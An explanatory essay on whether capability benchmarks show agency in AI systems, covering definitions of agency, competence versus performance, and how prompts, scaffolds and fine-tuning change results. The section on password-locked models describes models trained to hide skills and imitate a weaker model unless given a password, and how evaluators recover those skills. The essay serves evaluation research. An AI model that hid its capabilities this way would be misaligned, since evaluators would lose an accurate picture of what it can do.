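# Capability benchmarks and the assessment of agency in AI systems: how elicitation changes the result

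## What agency means and what capability benchmarks measure

Agency, in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, is the degree to which the system pursues goals, plans, and acts on its surroundings with some independence. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure what a system can do. Whether a high score on long, difficult tasks shows that a system has become more of an agent, as people often conclude, depends partly on the definition of "agent" and partly on how the testers set up the system before they scored it. Researchers use the word "agent" in at least half a dozen ways.

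Most of the AI systems discussed here contain a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

### From text to action

By itself, such a model only produces text. An ordinary computer program around the model has to turn that text into action. Bolin (2026) describes the steps in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex CLI, a program from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) that writes and edits software on the user's own computer.

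The program first assembles a prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the model may change and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. The software converts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number, and the model then generates new tokens one at a time.

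Generation involves chance. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and the software draws the next token with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At *T* = 1 the first has a probability of about 73 per cent; at *T* = 0.5 this rises to 88 per cent, and at *T* = 2 it falls to 62. The formula breaks down at zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, at least nominally.

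The model writes either a message to the user or a request for a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding program, not the model, runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message instead of a tool request, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so when the conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

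Engineers call the program around a model a scaffold or a harness. It supplies the tools, the memory, and the loop of action and observation. With a scaffold, a model can change a line of code itself instead of only telling a user which line to change.

### Three ways of dividing agency into parts

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that two leading developers define the term differently. OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The earliest, from a 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including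 a thermostat.

A yes-or-no verdict on such terms carries little information, and several authors have turned to profiles instead. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agents as points in a space of seven capacities. The space includes a sponge larva swimming towards the light and a robot vacuum cleaner, both at low positions. Three other accounts matter more here, because each serves a different purpose and therefore defines agency differently.

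Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) compares AI systems with one another and with animals by giving each system an agency profile on five dimensions. The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed in a minimal sense when it keeps seeking or restoring certain states under changing conditions, so that crediting it with a goal helps to predict its behaviour. Bacteria and chess engines meet this standard, but a pocket calculator does not, because crediting it with the goal of producing correct sums doesn't help to predict anything further about it. The higher grade of goal-directedness requires a system to represent the outcomes of its actions and their value, and to choose by expected value instead of repeating actions that were rewarded before. Psychologists test animals for this by making a reward worthless and observing whether the animal still works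 for it.

Autonomy, the second dimension, is the ability to function without human intervention. ChatGPT, as Dung notes, starts only when prompted, whereas a game-playing program keeps running by itself. A high degree of autonomy also requires that behaviour come more from learning than from what the designer built in. Direct impact on the world, which Dung calls efficacy, depends on whether a person has to carry out what the system proposes. A bare language model has none, a program that acts in a virtual world has a little, and a robot that works unsupervised has a great deal. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency on this dimension, though they score highly on all the others.

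The remaining two dimensions require more intelligence. Long-term planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system takes a step because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, tends to produce this sensitivity because it favours the largest total reward over the largest immediate one. Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing or revising them. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness off the list so that assessments of agency don't depend on disputes about consciousness.

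A system with no goals, such as a robot that moves at random, is not an agent on this account. Once a system has some minimal goal-directedness, the other four dimensions can vary independently. Strictly speaking, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on all five dimensions and higher on one or more. A chess program that plans deeply but acts only on a virtual board and a robot that plans poorly but moves real objects therefore cannot be ranked overall. A single agency score would require weights for the dimensions, which the account does not provide.

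Some of these properties therefore belong to a model and its scaffold together. Write access to a computer raises efficacy, and a trigger that starts the program whenever an email arrives raises autonomy, both without any change to the model.

The second account grew out of concern about harm. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, object to the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

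- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

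Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself, so the user no longer specifies which papers matter. A factory robot may run for months unattended and still lack agency in their sense, because its actions affect only the product it makes. Chan and colleagues set aside consciousness and moral agency, and they insist that people remain responsible for harm whatever the machine is called.

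*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems by Casper, Bailey and colleagues, traces the new risks of such systems to the four characteristics. For example, a chatbot that writes malicious code does harm when somebody runs the code, while an agent can break into a website directly. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), merged the four characteristics with the dimensions of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and a five-level scale of autonomy to produce four criteria: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. To meet these, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, have write access to a computer and choose its own tools, handle underspecified instructions across related tasks, and reach at least the level of autonomy at which user and system plan and execute together. From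 95 candidates, the index admitted 30 products that also met tests of impact and availability.

Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index from public documentation and ran no experiments, so it records what products allow more than how they behave. They still could not give each product a single level of autonomy. In some products, ordinary chat is at level 1, where the user directs everything, while a "deep research" mode is at levels 3 to 5.

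Governance needs grades of agency because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue, rules that treat all agents alike will either burden systems that merely follow a fixed workflow or leave independent ones with too little oversight. Their scale of autonomy adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

The third account, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) by Long, Sebo and colleagues, asks whether AI systems might soon be moral patients, meaning beings to whom others can have duties. Consciousness is one possible basis for that conclusion, and what the report calls robust agency is another. Robust agency has three levels. An intentional agent sets and pursues goals using beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also take a stance on those states, for example by accepting or rejecting its own desires. A rational agent can also assess whether its beliefs and actions are justified,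 and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

Each level of agency gives a different reason for moral concern. A being with desires may be better off when they are satisfied, even if it feels nothing. A being that can reflect can have preferences about how it relates to others, and a rational being can enter into agreements, which some theories treat as the basis of rights. The argument needs two premises: that robust agency suffices for moral patienthood, and that some near-future systems will have it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* defends each only as a realistic possibility. It does not claim that present systems have robust agency, though it counts language models with memory, planning and tools as a significant step towards it. It also leaves open whether beliefs and desires require felt experience.

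These accounts use some of the same words with different meanings. "Intentional" agency in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* does not require reflection on one's own attitudes, but "intentionality", the fifth dimension in Dung, does, at least under the conditions Dung offers. A browser agent can meet every threshold in the 2025 Index while it remains quite unclear whether it desires anything, and Staufer and colleagues state that their terms do not attribute human-like intentionality. An agency indicator, meaning an observable feature or test result that someone takes as evidence for agency, is therefore evidence only relative to a particular account. Three consecutive tool calls may be enough to establish that a product belongs in the Index, but they establish nothing about its welfare.

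### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark task consists of an input, often with a starting environment, and a criterion of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and the logic that scores it a grader. A grader may be code, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, each task is a report of a problem in a popular software project, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that worked before. The usual aggregate score is the share of tasks passed, so two systems can both score 50 per cent without passing any of the same tasks.

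An agent's benchmark score depends on what the grader checks. If a booking agent reports that it has reserved a flight, a grader that checks only this message will pass it even if the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader can also fail an agent that did well. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but failed the test as written. Someone assessing agency might well count that trial in the model's favour.

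The first question is whether a benchmark score is evidence of agency. Solving a programming task takes a series of dependent steps, which looks like planning. But Lassiter and Bent observe that the nine benchmarks on one prominent leaderboard for agents measure specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, and not the components of agency. Staufer and colleagues, who found capability benchmarks reported for 9 of the 30 products they studied, call for evaluations of agentic behaviour, not just model capabilities. Some researchers have since tried to measure goal-directedness separately from skill.

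### How the evaluator asks

The other question concerns the conditions of the test. A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it by default (philosophers disagree about what it means to have one). A propensity is what a system tends to do in a given kind of situation. For example, a driver who can park in a tight space but usually drives round the block for an easier one has the capability to park in tight spaces and a propensity to avoid them.

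Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to bring out a behaviour, including the wording of the prompt, the examples in it, the tools, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and any further training. The default condition is the prompt, settings and tools with which a system is ordinarily used. For a car's fuel consumption, the default condition would be the daily commute rather than the test track.

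It is hard to tell how much of a measured indicator of agency belongs to an AI agent and how much to the way the evaluator asked. One reason, as Chai and Railton remark, is that users still set most of the goals that these systems pursue. The prompt that opens a test of goal pursuit usually supplies the goal as well. The scaffold, or harness, also affects the result. In Anthropic's words, a test of "an agent" is a test of "the harness and the model working together". With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that shortening the conversation as it grew was not enough for strong performance on long tasks. The scaffold had to clear the context and restart the model from handover notes. An evaluator who had tried only the first method would have recorded a weakness at long tasks and attributed it to the model.

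## The difference between having a capacity and displaying it

A poor test result can mean that a system lacks a skill, or that something in the test kept the skill from showing. Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Everyday speech is full of false starts, broken rules and mid-sentence changes of plan, because speakers get distracted and have limited memories. Only an ideal speaker, free of such limits, would display competence directly, so linguists have to infer the rules a speaker has mastered from imperfect speech.

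### Competence behind a poor performance

Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, drawing on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as though they didn't know that things fall, but perhaps they just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore devised a test that doesn't depend on hand control, a puppet show in which some objects rest on a surface and others float in mid-air. Infants stare longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

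Allowing for a limitation can also help confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Firestone wants similarly "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines. An image classifier, for example, often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually answer freely about the same picture.

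Chomsky defines competence as knowledge, and it is doubtful whether a language model knows anything. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid this problem by redefining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily suspect that a language model's good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom suspect that a bad score hides competence. They call anything outside the competence under test that lowers performance an auxiliary factor.

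Hu and Frank wanted to know whether language models track grammatical agreement. One method is to show the model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask it to answer 1 or 2 for the better English sentence. The other is to measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence and check whether the grammatical one is more probable. The two methods gave different results, and models often did better on the second method. Answering the question also requires making explicit judgements about grammar, and a model can track agreement without that skill.

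Millière and Rathkopf regard a task demand as auxiliary when it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the competence being tested. Researchers can disagree about the second condition. Language models do well at analogies between strings of letters, such as continuing a pattern in the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell found that models do worse when the alphabet is scrambled, and concluded that they lack a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Further testing won't settle whether counting is an obstacle to analogical reasoning or a part of it, because the answer depends on what one means by analogical reasoning.

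### What "trying" means in a model

Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem, the meaning of "can". Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with the definition they think most practitioners tacitly use: a model has a capability if it reliably does the task under some conditions. They object that reliable success may be a coincidence. For example, a man who can't detect forgeries could still separate them from real Ming vases without a mistake by setting aside the worn ones, if the worn vases in that collection happened to be the forgeries.

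Their remedy adapts an idea about human ability that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. A person is able to do something if they would do it were they to try. For a model M and a task φ, the analysis becomes:

A model can do a task if and only if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds across instances of the task when it tries.

The conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software. A model tries to do φ, in a thin sense that requires no effort or will, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing φ. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

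Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, but not when the evaluator rewords the question to use "what is the sum of" instead of the plus sign. Now suppose the prompt had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, so the model would not be trying to add. If the prompt had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, an answer of 57 would fail the second check, because the answer could change even when the sum did not.

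To assess a capability, the evaluator runs many instances of the task under several sets of conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt, and checks whether the remaining ones succeed. If lucky successes are left aside, a benchmark score is then the product of two quantities:

score = *t* × *c*

where *t* is the share of tasks that the model attempts and *c* is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that attempts a fifth of the tasks and solves 90 per cent of those scores 18 per cent. So does a model that attempts everything and solves 18 per cent. The first is highly capable by this analysis and the second is not, though the benchmark cannot tell them apart.

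Harding and Sharadin use this difference to explain what common techniques do. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises *t*, since it helps specify which task the model should attempt. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning raises *c*. Training on human preferences, which developers use to make models harmless, mostly lowers *t* for harmful tasks and leaves *c* unchanged. This would explain why unusual prompts can often bring the harmful behaviour back.

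Giving every model the same prompt may be unfair, because the prompt may hinder one model more than another, much as a spoken test hinders a chimpanzee more than a child. Harding and Sharadin therefore conclude that the evaluator should find the conditions in which each model does best and compare the models there. HELM, a large evaluation framework by Liang and colleagues, instead keeps the prompts fixed, on the grounds that prompts are part of what users do. Both policies are defensible, depending on whether the evaluator wants to know what the models can do or what a user who doesn't tune prompts will get.

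The analysis has a known weak point. Someone might be able to dance but fail when they try, because trying makes them nervous. Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case in which, after training, no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, although "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. They mention that the analysis could also require some action leading to the result to be practically available to the model, and they suggest measuring availability by how probable the action is. What a model can do would then depend partly on what it is likely to do, which blurs the boundary between capability and propensity.

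### Reasonable prompts and failed searches

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal definitions for use in experiments. A system *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

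Both definitions have to exclude cheating. Greenblatt and colleagues do this by inspecting the prompt, while Harding and Sharadin inspect the output. In the dictionary case, a test of the output might replace the entry for *chien* with "table". If the model answers "table", its output was directed at copying entries rather than translating. Inspecting the prompt is quicker, but it doesn't clearly settle intermediate cases, such as a prompt with ten sample translations. The model might use them only to identify the task, or it might learn something new from them.

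Accounts of capability also differ on further training. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition excludes anything that only further training would bring out. Harding and Sharadin consider the trained model strictly a new model, but if the training took very few resources, they treat its success as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

On either definition, a model has a capability if there are suitable conditions under which it succeeds. One set of conditions is enough to prove such a claim, but to refute it an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try. A positive result therefore carries more weight than a negative one, provided that the model succeeds reliably over many instances and the evaluator has excluded coincidence and memorisation. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had largely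 memorised a standard data set on cause and effect, so its high score there was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

A failed search still counts for something, and how much it counts depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability, and let *h* be the probability that the search would find a working prompt if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the capability after all is

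*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)]

Let *p* be the prior probability that a system has a capability, and *h* the chance that a search would reveal the capability if the system had it. If *p* is 0.5 and a casual search with *h* = 0.2 finds nothing, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. If a thorough search with *h* = 0.9 finds nothing, it falls to 9 per cent. However, evaluators seldom know *h*, because they seldom know which capabilities their search has missed.

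### Searching for skills that are known to be there

Greenblatt and colleagues dealt with this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming task, a Deepseek model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learned to give answers as poor as those of a one-billion-parameter model. The team then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password by fine-tuning (further training on a limited set of examples). The model's performance with the password showed how much skill there was to recover.

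High-quality demonstrations made the hidden performance easy to recover. In tasks that call for long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and fine-tuning could even recover skills locked with a different password.

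Lower-quality demonstrations were less effective. Models trained on a mediocre model's answers did better than that model but often fell far short of their own hidden capability, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions from some safety evaluations of the time, in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

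The researchers also tried training without demonstrations, with a reward for each correct answer. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions per round and then trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in criticising code, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's default answers were so bad that it rarely produced a good solution to reinforce.

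These 2024 experiments used small models, and they estimate *h* only for skills hidden by a password lock, which is a simple switch. The team had also trained the hidden skill heavily beforehand, which may have made it easier to elicit than a naturally hidden skill would be. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

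A yes-or-no definition gives no way to express that one skill appears at the slightest hint and another only after a long search. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, treats ease of elicitation as a distance. A model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists that correspond to no words. The evaluator inserts them among the ordinary tokens and adjusts them, step by step, to bring the model's output closer to the target behaviour, while the model itself stays fixed. The conditional distance is the smallest number of these artificial tokens that does the job:

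*C*(M, D, T) = min { *n* : *L*(M, D, *n*) ≤ T }

Here D is the set of task examples, *L* is the model's error with the best soft prompt found at length *n*, and T is the maximum acceptable error. Where no natural threshold exists, Nordby looks for the length at which adding tokens stops helping.

Models of 70 to 410 million parameters needed very few artificial tokens to repeat a single token over and over. In the largest model, one artificial token cut the error from 19.8 to 0.16, and four brought it almost to zero. Finding a route across a small board took more, with gains up to about 16 tokens. Predicting chess moves took far more, with the smallest model improving up to about 512 tokens, and even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves.

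Nordby suspects that these models had no real chess ability, and that the long prompts were combining internal mechanisms that served other purposes. If so, a large distance can mean that the prompt is supplying the ability, as it does when it contains a dictionary. Nordby's models were tiny, most of the training stopped before it had converged, and failing to find a good soft prompt doesn't prove that none exists. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems often lack.

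### When elicitation supplies the agency

These elicitation methods all suit an evaluator who worries about dangerous skills. If any prompt can get a model to help make a weapon, somebody may find that prompt, so the evaluator should try to find it first. Agency is different because it depends partly on what a system does unasked. A prompt that tells a system to set itself subgoals, plan and check its progress may bring out an ability to plan, but it also supplies the decision to plan, which an independent planner would make itself.

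Two invented models, Larch and Rowan, make the difficulty concrete. Each receives 100 tasks of the same kind, such as "Arrange train travel to Leeds for these twelve people; the budget is £900." The cheap tickets are limited, and a model that books them in the order of the list runs out of money before the end. In one condition the prompt states only the goal. In the other it adds: "Make a plan first, check it against the budget, and revise it if necessary." Suppose that neither model ever succeeds without a plan, and that the results are these:

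| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only: tasks in which the model planned | 33 | 98 |
| Goal only: tasks completed | 30 | 88 |
| Told to plan: tasks in which the model planned | 100 | 100 |
| Told to plan: tasks completed | 90 | 90 |

An evaluator who follows the advice to compare models under their best conditions will use the longer prompt and find Larch and Rowan equal. Harding and Sharadin's procedure gives nearly the same result with the shorter prompt. If the evaluator counts as attempts only the tasks in which the model planned, Larch succeeds in 30 of 33 and Rowan in 88 of 98, about 90 per cent each. This is correct as a finding about the capability to plan, but it excludes the 67 tasks in which Larch started booking without planning, and those tasks are the main evidence that Larch is less of an agent than Rowan.

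"Would succeed if it tried" assumes part of what an assessment of agency is meant to find out. To test whether a model is trying, an evaluator checks whether a goal helps to predict a single output, which is close to Dung's minimal standard for goal-directedness. This does not weaken the analysis as an account of capability. Harding and Sharadin call models non-agents for convenience and leave open whether they are agents. They also recommend reporting a model's propensity to try alongside its capability when people care how often it will actually do something. But a capability result, obtained with *t* removed, should not be read as a measure of agency.

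The definition in terms of reasonable prompts gives the same result. The longer prompt is reasonable for testing the capability to plan, because it contains no plan and Larch still has to work out who travels when and on which ticket. But it is unreasonable for testing the tendency to plan unasked because, like the dictionary, it provides what the evaluator is looking for. Whether a prompt is reasonable depends on the property being tested, so a prompt that suits a test of skill may be useless for a test of agency.

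Larch's low figure under the shorter prompt could still be misleading. The software might allow it too few tokens to write a plan, or its general instructions might require brief answers. Removing such an obstacle doesn't create agency. If an evaluator raised the token limit and deleted the brevity requirement without mentioning planning, and Larch then planned in most of the tasks, the original set-up had been suppressing its tendency to plan.

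Deciding what counts as an obstacle is harder when the missing element is motivation. Millière and Rathkopf cite the mirror test, in which an animal with a mark on its body sees its reflection. An animal may recognise itself but leave the mark alone because it does not want to remove it. A researcher studying self-recognition would treat this lack of motivation as an auxiliary factor, while one studying what animals do of their own accord would treat it as a result.

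Elicitation can also create agency. If an engineer fine-tunes Larch on examples of good planning until it plans without a reminder, the resulting system has more agency than Larch had. Greenblatt and colleagues remark that, outside experiments like theirs, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability or adds a new one. A scaffold that inserts the planning instruction before every task has a similar effect, since the user now deals with a system that plans unasked. A finding about that whole system can be accurate, but it is a mistake to attribute it to the model alone or to a product that runs without the scaffold.

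How much elicitation matters depends on the account of agency. Chan and colleagues treat the ability to work from underspecified instructions as a mark of agency, so elicitation matters a great deal for them because each added instruction changes what they want to assess. It matters less for the reflective agency described in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which concerns what a being can do with its own beliefs and desires. Someone who examines their motives only when a friend asks about them has still shown that they can do it.

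### People need instructions too

One may object that people would fail this standard. New employees wait to hear what the job is, and most would not do it unpaid, yet nobody concludes that they are not agents. Psychologists also explain a task to volunteers before testing them. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which such preparation changed the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

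The objection is sound against anyone who counts only wholly unprompted behaviour as agency. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. Requiring a model to show initiative without any briefing would be a good example. If people are told the goal, the rules and the stakes before they start, a model compared with them should be told too.

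But Larch and Rowan received the same briefing and behaved differently. People differ in the same way. When two assistants are told "please arrange the travel", one thinks of checking the total cost and the other has to be told. Both needed an instruction, but most employers would still say that the first shows more initiative. The objection therefore justifies telling a model what the goal is, but not telling it how to pursue the goal and then crediting it with having thought of the method.

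Evaluators also have far more evidence about a person than about many language models. A volunteer who waits for instructions in a laboratory has signed up for the study, found the building and perhaps planned how to spend the fee, so a passive hour there gives no reason to doubt their agency. Many language models run only when someone prompts them, so their responses are nearly all the behaviour an evaluator can observe.

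A bonus works only on someone who wants money, so a person's response to it reveals a goal they already had. An instruction to a model may work similarly if training has given the model a lasting disposition to do what users want, or it may only make a plan the most probable next text. To investigate this, one could give Larch the planning instruction once, then set more travel tasks in the same conversation without repeating it. A person who had learned that the budget mattered would probably keep checking it. If Larch went back to booking tickets in the order of the list, its planning would have depended on the instruction each time.

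## What a benchmark score can show about agency

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what its users take it to measure. A spelling test is a valid test of spelling but a poor test of intelligence, even if intelligent people spell somewhat better on average. Most capability benchmarks plausibly measure the skill their designers had in mind, such as repairing software. Anyone who also uses the scores to judge how far a system is an agent needs a separate argument for doing so.

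That argument may hold for only some parts of agency, so it helps to consider Dung's five dimensions separately. Most of the material comes from Lassiter and Bent's survey, which sorts metrics and benchmarks under five headings of its own: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence. These headings match Dung's dimensions only loosely, and some of the metrics measure something other than what their heading suggests.

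### Which benchmarks bear on which dimension

Tests of navigation and tool use are plentiful. They seem to bear on efficacy, the ability to affect the world without a person in between. For navigation, researchers commonly use a score that rewards reaching a goal by a short route:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢ ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the agent reached the goal on attempt *i* and 0 if it didn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. If an agent takes the shortest route on one attempt, takes a route twice as long on another, and fails to reach the goal on a third, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. If a person steered a robot along the same routes by remote control, the robot would get the same score, though on Dung's account it would have almost no efficacy.

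Tool-use benchmarks have a similar gap. MultiCAT-Bench, one of those in the survey, counts a response as correct if the model calls the right tools with the right parameters, or calls none when the task needs none. This measures how well the model uses tools that the evaluator provides. How much a product can do to the outside world depends on the access its developer and user grant it, and to find that out an assessor has to read the documentation or watch the product at work.

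Benchmarks provide stronger evidence of planning than of other parts of agency. If the last steps of a task depend on what the system did or learned in the first ones, the task is hard to finish without taking some account of what comes later. One metric in the survey, from Meshkov, counts how often an agent correctly reuses information from earlier steps, and his longest tests have eight or more steps. Another compares an agent's actions with a reference plan, position by position, which can penalise good planning. If the reference plan is to book the train, then the hotel, then write to the guests, an agent that books the hotel before the train because rooms are running out matches the plan on only one action of three.

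Dung suggests a stricter sign of planning, which is that the system consistently serves a long-term goal at the expense of less important short-term ones. The planning metrics in the survey don't set up such conflicts. Dung also accepts evidence that doesn't involve a score. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, simulates possible continuations before it moves, and knowing this is enough to credit it with some planning.

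Capability scores are a poor guide to autonomy because a developer can change a system's autonomy without changing its skills. The same coding model can ask permission before every command in one product and never ask in another. Yet Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. They cite Feng and colleagues, who want evaluators to measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. A related metric is how often a supervisor had to step in, but a low figure is ambiguous because the tasks may have been easy or the supervisor inattentive.

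Autonomy in Dung's sense also includes starting to act without a prompt, but a benchmark trial begins with one. To fill this gap, Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, proposes a test of self-direction between tasks, which removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. So far this is one person's proposal. Presgraves did all the scoring, scored five of the six systems provisionally and mainly from documentation, and developed the sixth, which received the highest score.

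The higher grade of autonomy depends on learning. One metric that Lassiter and Bent list for adaptation is a model's score with worked examples minus its score without them. A large difference doesn't prove learning, since the model may only have used the examples to identify which task to attempt.

The survey's most obvious metric for goal-directedness is the goal completion rate, which is the share of tasks passed and so an ordinary benchmark score. The Functional Intentionality Test, by Chiappetta and Mahari, comes closer to measuring goal-directedness itself. An evaluator gives a system a goal and then introduces ambiguity, distractions and attempts to redirect it. A system that only reacts gets 0 for purpose, and one whose goals persist across contexts gets 4. This resembles Dung's minimal standard. For the higher grade, the survey's goal-directedness metrics include nothing like the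 animal experiments with devalued rewards.

Almost no benchmark measures whether a system acts for reasons. The closest metrics compare an agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate, but an agent could predict its successes perfectly without considering whether its reason for doing the task was a good one. Dung thinks acting for reasons can still be studied through tests of whether a system revises its beliefs when it gets new evidence, dedicated tests of whether it reflects on its own states, and methods that track its internal representations.

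Temporal coherence, the fifth heading in the survey, has no counterpart in Dung. It covers how consistent a system's memory, context and intent stay as it runs. All of the survey's metrics for it come from McCants, who proposes measuring how far a system's internal state drifts from a reference state. Lassiter and Bent found no benchmark for it and recommend that someone build one.

### From long tasks to agency

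People who infer agency from a benchmark result usually reason as follows. The system completes tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Nobody could complete such a task without keeping a goal in view, planning, and recovering from mistakes. The system must therefore do these things too, and a system that does them is an agent.

When a person completes a task, it is reasonable to credit them with a goal, a plan and persistence, because they have to bring all three to the task themselves. Crediting a model with all three for the same success is a mistake, because the test setup can supply them. The task description supplies the goal. The scaffold may supply the plan, for instance by making the model list its steps, carry them out one at a time and check each result. The scaffold can also supply the persistence. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, and the scaffold allows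 up to ten attempts, stopping when the tests pass, the model will succeed about 89 per cent of the time, assuming that the attempts are independent. A person who tried ten times would count as persistent, but here the persistence comes from a loop that an engineer wrote, and the model begins each attempt as if it were the first.

A low score doesn't show a lack of agency either. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they behave flexibly and acquire new preferences over their lives, but a cat, like most people, would score zero on any programming benchmark. An agent may also fail because it lacks a tool. Lassiter and Bent imagine an agent that has to remove anti-theft tags from clothing after somebody has moved its detaching tool to another work station.

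Small lapses in skill do more damage on long tasks. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a system that could design and carry out a cake recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and still leave a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with a probability of 0.98, the system completes the task 36 per cent of the time. At 0.995 per step, it does so 78 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore more than double the score on tasks of this length by making each step slightly more reliable, without changing the system's goals or plans.

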